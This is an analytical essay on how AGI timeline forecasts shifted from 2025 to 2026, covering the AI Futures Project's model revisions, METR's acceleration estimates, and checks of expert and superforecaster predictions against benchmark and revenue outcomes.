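The mode of a forecast can come well before the median if later dates together hold a lot of probability. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029, 8% to 2030, and the remaining 45% to later years or never. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%.

The group defines AGI as Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It also forecasts two earlier milestones. An Automated Coder (AC) is AI so good at coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

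| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | AC | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

Before 2025, both forecasters had been moving their dates earlier for years. Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's went from 2060 in 2021 to 2032 in December 2024. He moved his median ten years earlier in July 2022 alone, after badly underestimating how fast AI would improve on two well-known benchmarks.

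### December 2025: a new model and later dates

In 2025 the group moved its dates later, mainly because it rebuilt its model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the new model, which measures progress in effective compute. To set the threshold for an AC, the forecaster chooses the 80% time horizon it would need, then extends METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute a model with that horizon would take.

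Effective compute grows towards the threshold as the company buys chips and finds better algorithms. AI gradually takes over more of the coding, so researchers can set up experiments faster and find better algorithms sooner. This feedback is limited because the company still has to wait for the experiments to run on the chips it has.

After the AC arrives, the most important variable is research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. AI becomes a SAR when its taste matches that of the best human researcher. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, but the remaining ideas also become harder to find. To see which effect wins, suppose that each doubling of research speed takes b times as long as the one before. If the first takes time T, the total time for all later doublings as well is

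T·(1 + b + b² + …) = T / (1 − b), when b is less than 1

The model behind *AI 2027* had a b of about 0.7, meaning each doubling would take about 0.7 times as long as the last, so an endless series of doublings would fit into 3.3 times the length of the first. In practice, AI would reach some limit before then. In the new model, Lifland's median parameters give a b of 1.2 if only taste is improving, so each doubling takes longer than the last, and rapid progress also needs more chips. But b is below 1 in 38% of the simulations.

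The new model also predicts a later date for full automation of coding. With Lifland's median parameters, the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than the AC, moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one.

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Slower growth in the company's compute and staff | 1 year |
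| Counting compute for experiments as an input to research | 1 year |
| Revised parameters, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |

Only about seven months of this delay came from time horizons growing more slowly than the authors had expected. Much of the rest came from correcting mistakes in the old model. The authors had unknowingly assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, the rate of algorithmic progress would double permanently, even though faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. The model also had a bug that overstated how much AI would help before it could do all the coding. The later dates were therefore weak evidence that AI progress had slowed.

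The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delay of about three years. The AI Futures Project objected that this article and several others had compared the mode of the old forecast with the new model's output for median parameters. Comparing each author's TED-AI medians instead gives a delay of about two and a half years for Kokotajlo and three and a half for Lifland, so the reported delay was about right. Some of the other articles, however, wrongly implied that the group had once been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027.

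The new dates were also fragile because they depended on how the time-horizon trend was assumed to accelerate. Kokotajlo prefers a trend in which each doubling comes faster than the last. He reasons that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the horizon must become infinite at some finite date. This argument doesn't determine when the doublings start to speed up. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing the parameter for this acceleration can move the AC from 2028 to 2049. With a steady exponential and his other parameters unchanged, Kokotajlo's model gave 2034, five years later than his preferred version.

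### April 2026: faster growth and a lower threshold

By April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had moved their AC medians earlier again, by about a year and a half, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. New models had continued the fast trend in time horizons, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an AC would need, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

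Lowering the threshold from three years to one removes log₂(3), or about 1.6, doublings. At four months per doubling, this brings the AC forward by about six months. The date would move by that much even if every AI system had the same measured horizon as before.

The change in doubling time has a larger effect than the lower threshold. Suppose the best model has an 80% horizon of one hour, and a work-year is 2,000 hours. Reaching three work-years takes about 12.6 doublings, which is 69 months at the old rate and 50 at the new one. If the doubling time stays constant, the faster rate brings the date forward by about 19 months and the lower threshold by another six. Both effects are smaller if the trend accelerates, because the last doublings are then the quickest.

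Kokotajlo had some reason to lower the threshold. If a model with a horizon of a few hours is already more useful than he expected, an AC may need a shorter horizon than he thought. But this is a judgement about the usefulness of one model, and nobody can test it properly until an AC exists.

The authors also compare real events with their scenario. In February, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The group turns such a grade into a date by stretching the time between the scenario's publication and its automation of coding:

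date = 2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) / pace

A pace of 0.65 gives the end of 2027 or the start of 2028. This assumes that real progress will follow the story's curve, including its sharp acceleration, at a constant fraction of the speed. Progress that has matched the gradual early part of the curve is only limited evidence that it will follow the rest.

### August 2026: uplift and revenue

The group still disliked relying on time horizons because nobody knows what horizon an AC needs or whether any finite horizon would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to set the threshold.

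Their favourite is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. A simple version assumes that the gain over working without AI, or uplift minus one, grows exponentially:

wait = d × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

Here U is today's uplift, U* is the uplift at which AI becomes an AC, and d is the doubling time of the gain. Kokotajlo estimates U at 2, U* at 20 and d at five months. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the AC in May 2028. The table shows how much this result depends on today's uplift.

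| Today's uplift | Basis | Wait | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, from a METR study | 44 months | spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 months | September 2027 |

The doubling time is also uncertain. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift was 1.25 for one model and 4 for another seven months later, so the gain doubled about every two months. But the first figure is a median for some of the heaviest users at the company of Claude Code, its coding agent, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. Some of the increase may come from the change in method. Kokotajlo's estimate of five months is more cautious, partly because researchers he respects think uplift is growing more slowly.

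A reader raises a more basic problem in a comment under the post. If AI makes programmers much faster but can't work without them, a company that fires them gets nothing done, however large the uplift. This problem doesn't arise in the model because the AI Futures Project assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, and considers it unrealistic that people will always remain better at some important ones. The assumption is probably right in the long run, but average uplift is weak evidence about when AI will be able to do the last few tasks.

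A leading company's annualized revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The revenue method extends this relation to the revenue the authors thought a company would have when it first built an AC. They expected revenue growth to slow soon, so they used current growth of five- to sevenfold a year instead of Anthropic's recent tenfold.

Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him basically the same date for the AC. This agreement is encouraging, but the methods are not fully independent, because the same person guessed the parameters for all three and they all rely on the same model of how effective compute grows. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

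They also raised their estimate of how fast events were moving to 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the formula puts the AC in mid-2027. Some predictions were much further off. For example, China's government did not appear to have merged the country's AI projects, and a survey showed no increase in how much the public thought about AI. AI's effect on research speed was also well behind the scenario, partly because they had lowered their estimate of what that effect was when the scenario began.

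Forecasters using the same model still disagreed widely. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the AC ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Lifland made more allowance for errors in the model and for shortages of training data.

In the August post, the group also clarified that these dates assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible. Some authors had assumed this in earlier forecasts, but the group's documentation had implied the opposite, so the older and newer dates are not perfectly comparable.

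### November 2026: superhuman researchers in 2027

Less than three months later, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded within days in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expected a SAR in 2027 and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

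METR had guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. The authors take this to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which is roughly 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74), and calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Progress that takes 24 months in the scenario would then have taken 19, about 125% of the scenario's pace. In August, AI's effect on research speed had been one of the measures furthest behind the scenario. Either the effect grew very quickly, or at least one of the two estimates was poor.

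The authors used six methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive. The first extends the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line until it matches the best human's. It assumes that automation brings no further acceleration, yet gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty in the parameters.

Another method extrapolates the speed-up that staff report in their own work, and gives mid-2028. The authors think staff may exaggerate their gains, but also that the trend may be faster than exponential. A similar extrapolation from Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does at each level of automation gives late 2027.

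A more complicated calculation uses how much AI's help with research grows with each extra point of measured capability. That growth seems to be speeding up, and extending the trend gives a date of December 2027 if the staff reports are accurate. If AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, the recent rise was steeper, and the date moves to July 2027.

Tom Davidson's toy model predicts superintelligence in about a year, which would put a SAR in 2027. But this prediction assumes that AI can keep accelerating software progress without more chips, which is one of the main points in dispute.

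The last method runs the group's full model many times and keeps only the simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. The median date for a SAR in those simulations is February 2027. The date moves later if the simulations must also have a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, because going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower growth than in most of the simulations that meet the first condition.

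The methods that give a specific date all put a SAR between early 2027 and mid-2028, but they share much of their evidence. METR's estimate, the staff reports and the automation levels all come from Anthropic, so if Anthropic is unusual or its data are misleading, several of the methods will be wrong in the same direction.

### Learning from a surprise

Even in Kokotajlo's August simulations, AI had less than a 4% chance of speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. Keeping only the simulations that match METR's estimate therefore discards more than 96% of them. AI's contribution to research grows unusually fast in the remaining simulations, so most of them also reach a SAR soon, which is why a single estimate could move the forecast so far.

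But filtering treats METR's estimate as a known fact. Suppose the forecaster starts with a 4% probability that the speed-up is really that large. If it is, METR has a 60% chance of reporting a result like this one, and if it isn't, a 10% chance. These percentages are invented, except for the 4%. Bayes' rule then gives

(0.04 × 0.6) / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 20%

To reach 50%, the forecaster would have to put METR's chance of wrongly reporting such a result at only 2.5%. METR is less certain than that about the size of the acceleration. It said it would not be surprised by an overall figure of 1.3. If AI's share were still 80%, that would mean an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.2.

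The forecaster could instead conclude that the August model was wrong and that the 4% was too low. The same calculation gives 51% if it starts from 15%. The authors think their model was wrong but reached no firm conclusion about why. Filtering can select better parameters but can't fix a mistake in the model's structure. That is a good reason to give the very early date of February 2027 less weight than the simpler extrapolations.

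### From AI research to everything else

Tadepalli's point that METR studied only the automation of AI research matters most for the step from a SAR to TED-AI. In the group's model, TED-AI is a further milestone in AI research, so faster research brings it closer almost automatically. But a SAR might have to wait for evidence from other fields that it can't produce alone.

For example, a SAR might design a better training method in a few days. But it might have to wait a year for a clinical trial to finish before learning whether its advice on running the trial was good. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible, but says he has not thought about it enough to take a firm position.

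The authors had partly anticipated this objection. In December 2025 they called their model's translation from AI research to general abilities "very rough". Kokotajlo argued then that AI may still lack important abilities, such as learning on the job or from small amounts of data, but that automated research would soon find ways to add them. If so, a SAR could reduce the need for data instead of waiting for more.

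Lifland expected this stage to go faster than the model predicted, since AI would also help design and build chips and automate other parts of the economy. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster, adjusted in the opposite direction in August. He set a six-month minimum for going from an AC to TED-AI in about a quarter of his simulations, to allow for delays that an idealized model might miss.

Kokotajlo's argument makes a short step from a SAR to TED-AI believable, but nobody has measured how well skill in AI research carries over to other fields. The November forecast relies heavily on that step being short. If a SAR has a 75% chance of arriving in 2027, and TED-AI comes only after a SAR, then a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 implies a 47–87% chance that TED-AI follows a 2027 SAR by the end of that year. If the chance of such a quick step were only 20%, the chance of TED-AI before 2028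 would be 15%.

### Lopsided updates and missing evidence

Tadepalli also describes people's updates as "suspiciously asymmetric", noting that some wrote about feeling physically ill when METR's report came out. If forecasters react strongly to alarming evidence and barely notice reassuring evidence, their dates will become too early even if every report is accurate. OpenAI's and Google's internal records are a useful test of this, because they became public in the same autumn and suggest slower progress. Naam argues that the progress they show falls far short of what *AI 2027* projected, though he also thinks forecasters have often been impressively accurate.

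The AI Futures Project's history is a fairly good defence against this charge, because a group that accepted only alarming evidence would not have moved its forecasts later as its members did in 2025. Kokotajlo moved his AGI median later several times, from 2027 at the start of the year to about 2030 in November. Lifland moved his to a later date that July, after corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down.

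Criticism of the redactions in METR's report is harder for the authors to answer, because they don't control what is redacted. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who is very worried by METR's findings, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

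The missing material matters most for AI's share of the acceleration. If AI accounted for 40% of a doubling instead of 80%, it would have sped up progress by a factor of only about 1.3, and the group would have had much less reason to change its dates. The authors acknowledge that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, but think these are very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions.

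Mowshowitz takes a position between AI 2027 and its critics. On thezvi, he puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. Assuming nothing is done to slow AI down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody had built something close to a SAR by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, but he thinks giving it no meaningful chance is clearly a mistake.

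Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his own forecast after METR's report, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing rapid acceleration. He thought many of the large updates were overdue. The AI Futures Project had noted in April that some company researchers expected automated AI research sooner than the project did, but it gave their claims little weight. If Mowshowitz is right, part of the project's November change was a late response to those claims.

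## Forecasts of 2025 checked against 2026

Many people outside AI companies also made numerical forecasts of what AI would do in 2025 and 2026. Enough of those forecasts can now be checked to compare people who extended the trends with people who expected AI to do little beyond what it had already demonstrated.

### Todd's comparison

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of results with forecasts from superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. For the numerical questions, he compared the forecasts with the outcome, or with the latest figure if the deadline had not passed. He did not calculate a formal accuracy score.

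Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, but AI experts underestimated it too. For the most part, only company leaders expected too much. Todd thinks anyone who had changed their six-month predictions to a range of six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

Several of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025 to survey AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd joined the panel that August. The table combines his figures with those in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

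| Question | Other forecasters | Todd | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems), end of 2026 | mostly lower than Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 23% | 33% or 53%, depending on the source, around the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 to 3.5 hours | 6 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
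| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | range included the outcome | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $225 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Some of these results are less reliable than they look. The 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro is GPT-5.2's score on problems from one calendar quarter, and a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute post pointed out that there were only 15 of them. GPT-5.2 solved five, while earlier models had together solved three.

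Todd traces his misses to two mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He had also misread how benchmark scores rise. On a logistic curve, steady progress multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by a constant factor. Going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds, and so does going from 10% to 20%. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months and progress stays steady, it reaches 42% two years later, whereas adding two points every six months would give only 12%.

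Checking the forecasts in October also makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. The best score on a benchmark can only go up, so a forecast of 14% for the end of 2026 was shown to be too low once a model scored 33%, but no forecast could be shown to be too high until the year ended.

Revenue may be an example. In autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of about $130 billion a year. That is 1.4 times the superforecasters' forecast, while Todd's forecast of $225 billion is 1.7 times the run rate. If his question covered the same companies, the superforecasters will probably be closer. Todd acknowledges that he may have been too optimistic about revenue.

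The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. LEAP's median expert was less pessimistic, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to solve one by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027.

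In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of these problems, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Formal validation could take several years, so the question remains open. But OpenAI has also claimed solutions to hundreds of other open problems, and it would be surprising if none of them were correct. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted progress of this kind, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

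### Experts and simple trend lines

The Forecasting Research Institute found the same bias in older forecasts. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives results for 38 questions from the XPT, the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament. Four of them were about AI systems' performance on tests, and the table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

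| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' four questions were not independent, because a model that gets better at one of these tests usually gets better at the others. Multiplying their four probabilities, which gives about one in 32,000, therefore overstates how badly they did. They made something closer to one mistake about one trend. Todd's benchmarks are not independent either, since they all cover the same 18 months of the same trend.

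Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, individual forecasters failed to beat either an algorithm that extended the current trend or one that predicted no change. Both algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly, or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the algorithm that extended the trend.

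People who already expected rapid progress forecast benchmark scores much more accurately. The AI Digest, a newsletter and website, asked 421 people, mostly from its own audience, to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

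| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
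| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

OpenAI's o3 model raised the starting scores on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified to 24% and 71.7% while the survey was open, so some respondents were forecasting from higher scores than the table suggests. Even so, the survey's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was almost exactly right, and higher than Todd's forecast for a year later. The respondents' revenue forecasts were far too low. Many assumed that revenue would keep growing two- to threefold a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold.

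Within this group, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better than those with later dates, and perhaps slightly worse, though the difference could be chance. Someone may have a late date because they expect slow progress on benchmarks, or because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to real work. The results of 2025 and 2026 are strong evidence against slow benchmark progress, but almost none against the view that benchmarks are a poor guide to real work.

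This makes it hard to correct the LEAP panel's dates for AGI. In spring 2026 the panel forecast when most of its members would agree that AGI existed. Its definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system that automated all AI research but fell short of this standard in law would not qualify.

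The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert's dates were 2039 for a 25% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2065 for 75%. Superforecasters gave a 50% date of 2047 on the same assumption. If the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century is included, the experts' probability reaches 50% only around 2057.

The Forecasting Research Institute says its median expert is probably underestimating benchmark progress substantially. An earlier date than 2050 would be a natural correction, but nobody knows how much earlier. In the XPT, the institute found no significant correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risks, so accuracy about next year's scores may be little help in identifying who is right about 2050.

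### Tasks AI cannot do yet

Careful people who start from what AI can do often predict progress that is too slow. Erdil (2025) offers an explanation in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, published by Epoch AI. Extrapolation usually works for tasks that AI can already do at least minimally well. It fails for tasks AI can't do at all, because a score stuck near zero gives no useful trend to extrapolate. Erdil expects most of AI's future economic value to come from such tasks, so anyone who relies on present performance will underestimate that value.

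He has good examples. Andrew Ng's 2016 table of AI's abilities omits programming, mathematics and image generation. In a 2013 economics paper estimating which jobs computers could take over, Frey and Osborne assumed that a programmer would always have to write down the procedure. Deep learning made that assumption obsolete within a decade.

Erdil also reconstructs Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise economic output by only about 0.7% over ten years. The reconstruction assumes that about 20% of work, measured by wages, is exposed to language models, that 23% of this exposed work is worth the cost of automating, and that each automated task becomes about 15% cheaper. So 4.6% of all work becomes about 17.6% more productive, for a total gain of roughly 0.8%. The arithmetic is correct, but the estimate covers only a better version of the language models of the early 2020s and makes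 no allowance for AI doing work that those models could not do.

Erdil prefers to base his estimate on the brain, much as Cotra did. He argues that developers already have enough computation and data to match a human lifetime of learning on most tasks, and lack only an algorithm as good as the brain's. He assumes that finding one will take between 10^30 FLOP, the upper end of his estimate of what people have used so far, and 10^45 FLOP, with every order of magnitude equally likely. A thousandfold increase by 2030 covers three of the 15 orders of magnitude, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, though he thinks the true figure is significantly higher because developers can compensate for a worse algorithm with more computation.

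The 20% seems to deserve no more trust than a trend line. The even spread of probability across 15 orders of magnitude reflects ignorance about the threshold, and no measurement taken before 2030 could show that it was wrong. Erdil has publicly argued for AGI timelines of several decades, so one can accept his objection to extrapolation without expecting AGI early.

He predicted that AI would master scientific reasoning relatively early, because evolution has not given people especially efficient algorithms for it. Progress in mathematics since then has supported his prediction. Todd had expected a larger gap between AI's ability to solve hard problems with known answers and its ability to produce new insights.

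But Erdil's historical cases are mostly ones where the sceptics were wrong, and plenty of optimistic forecasts have failed. In the XPT, superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and domain experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. A reader of *The case for AGI by 2030*, the article Todd was re-examining, gave the example of Elon Musk, who predicted almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully autonomous driving was about a year away.

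A forecaster who asks for proof will be late to predict every capability that arrives, but will also avoid wrongly predicting ones that don't. To tell which effect is larger, we would need a list, written years ago, of the capabilities AI lacked then, including all those it still lacks, and Erdil doesn't provide one.

### Scoring a forecast before the event

Yearly track records also make people who wait for proof look better at forecasting than they are. Suppose a milestone arrives in the tenth year, and one forecaster gives it a 0% chance every year while another gives it 10%. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better.

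After nine years without the event, the forecaster who said 0% each year has a perfect average score of 0, and the one who said 10% has 0.01. When the event happens in the tenth year, their averages become 0.10 and 0.09. The more useful forecaster has the worse average until the event happens, and by then it is too late to act on the forecast.

In March 2026, Marcus wrote in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that projections of imminent AGI had always been "widely off the mark". He is right that AGI has not arrived so far, and it may never arrive, but he could have written the same thing if it were only a year away.

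Company leaders' predictions are hard to score for a different reason. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027 (Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines the claim). If Todd's rule for six-month predictions held for longer ones, powerful AI could arrive as late as autumn 2030 and the prediction would still count as roughly right, which is a generous standard. The reader who brought up Musk also noticed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been saying for 20 months that something like AGI was two to three years away.

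Naam points out that the questions that resolve quickly are also mostly about well-defined tasks that a machine can grade, so the record gives much less evidence about work where success is hard to check.

In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania separates the prediction that AI would improve very fast, which has clearly been correct, from the prediction that it would transform the world, which has not come true so far. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. The questions about GDP and employment are the closest to the definition of transformative AI, and a forecast of no change has done very well on them.

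### The swings of 2025

Forecasts shifted in both directions during this period, often by more than the measurements did. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) begins with the excitement over OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3. OpenAI had trained them on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and code, and many people hoped the skill would carry over to everything else. In January 2025 Sam Altman said, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI."

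By the second half of 2025 the mood had reversed. Models that were excellent at mathematics still couldn't reliably book a flight. Analysts had also concluded that more than two-thirds of the improvement came from running models for longer on each problem, which companies could not keep scaling up without far more chips. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who influenced this change in mood, argued in June that getting humanlike labour out of language models was hard, partly because they don't keep learning on the job (Patel, 2025). Over the year, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved more than two years later.

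At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt put the chance of AI that could fully automate AI research at 25% by the start of 2029 and 50% by the start of 2033. He lowered these to about 15% and 45% that August in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025). He had thought that a large expansion of reinforcement learning might produce a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August, but it hadn't. He told a reader of Redwood Research's blog (2025) that most of the update came from the year as a whole, not from GPT-5.

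This seems a reasonable response to the evidence he had. Going from 25% to 15% means treating what happened as about twice as likely if the early date was wrong as if it was right. That is a moderate update for someone whose prediction of a jump has failed.

Greenblatt's forecast of the pace was less accurate. Time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, but he suspected that o3 had been a one-time jump and expected a doubling every 170 days over the next two years. At that rate, GPT-5's 3.6 hours would have grown to just under 10 hours by April 2026. METR's rough figure for Claude Mythos Preview was 16 hours, which implies a doubling about every 113 days. Both measurements are very uncertain, but he seems to have made the same mistake as Todd, expecting a fast trend to slow partway to its earlier rate.

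That pace is also close to the 96-day doubling time he thought AI would need to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. He gave that outcome only about a 25% chance. He expected research engineering to be automated later still, probably well over a year after AI could do month-long tasks. Nothing since has tested that part of his forecast.

Wiblin recorded his explanation of the pessimism in January 2026, just as the pessimism was ending. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), he calls the explanation possibly "the worst-timed thing I've ever published". The programmer Andrej Karpathy had dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 then came out, and by December he was comparing agents to a powerful alien tool.

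The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no comparable swing. By Wiblin's reading, it had been rising two to three times as fast since September 2024 as it had before, and GPT-5, which the public regarded as a flop, was on the trend. Steady improvement can still make a product useful quite suddenly. If an agent gets each step of a 20-step job right 95% of the time, it finishes the whole job 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 82% of the time, and handing over the job starts to be worthwhile.

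The pessimists of 2025 were right that skill at mathematics had not spread to everything else, but wrong to expect that agents would therefore stay unreliable. Wiblin saw no progress on the supposed obstacles, such as learning on the job, so more training on the right tasks was apparently enough to make agents more reliable. He had suspected something like this in January, when he said he wasn't confident in his own explanation because companies had always found something new to scale up when the last thing stopped working. *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* made a similar point at the time. By July, Wiblin also thought that longer thinking time had contributed less than people believed, which removed one of the main reasons to expect a slowdown.

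Patel's argument holds up better than its timing suggests. He was writing about humanlike labour in general, and an agent that can finish a well-specified programming job is still far from an employee who improves over the first six months.

Wiblin was more careful about the excitement of 2026. He pointed out, for example, that people who already knew the software might do some of METR's tasks in a tenth of the time. But in July he wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for a combined run rate of over $200 billion by the end of the year. By autumn, their combined run rate was about $130 billion.
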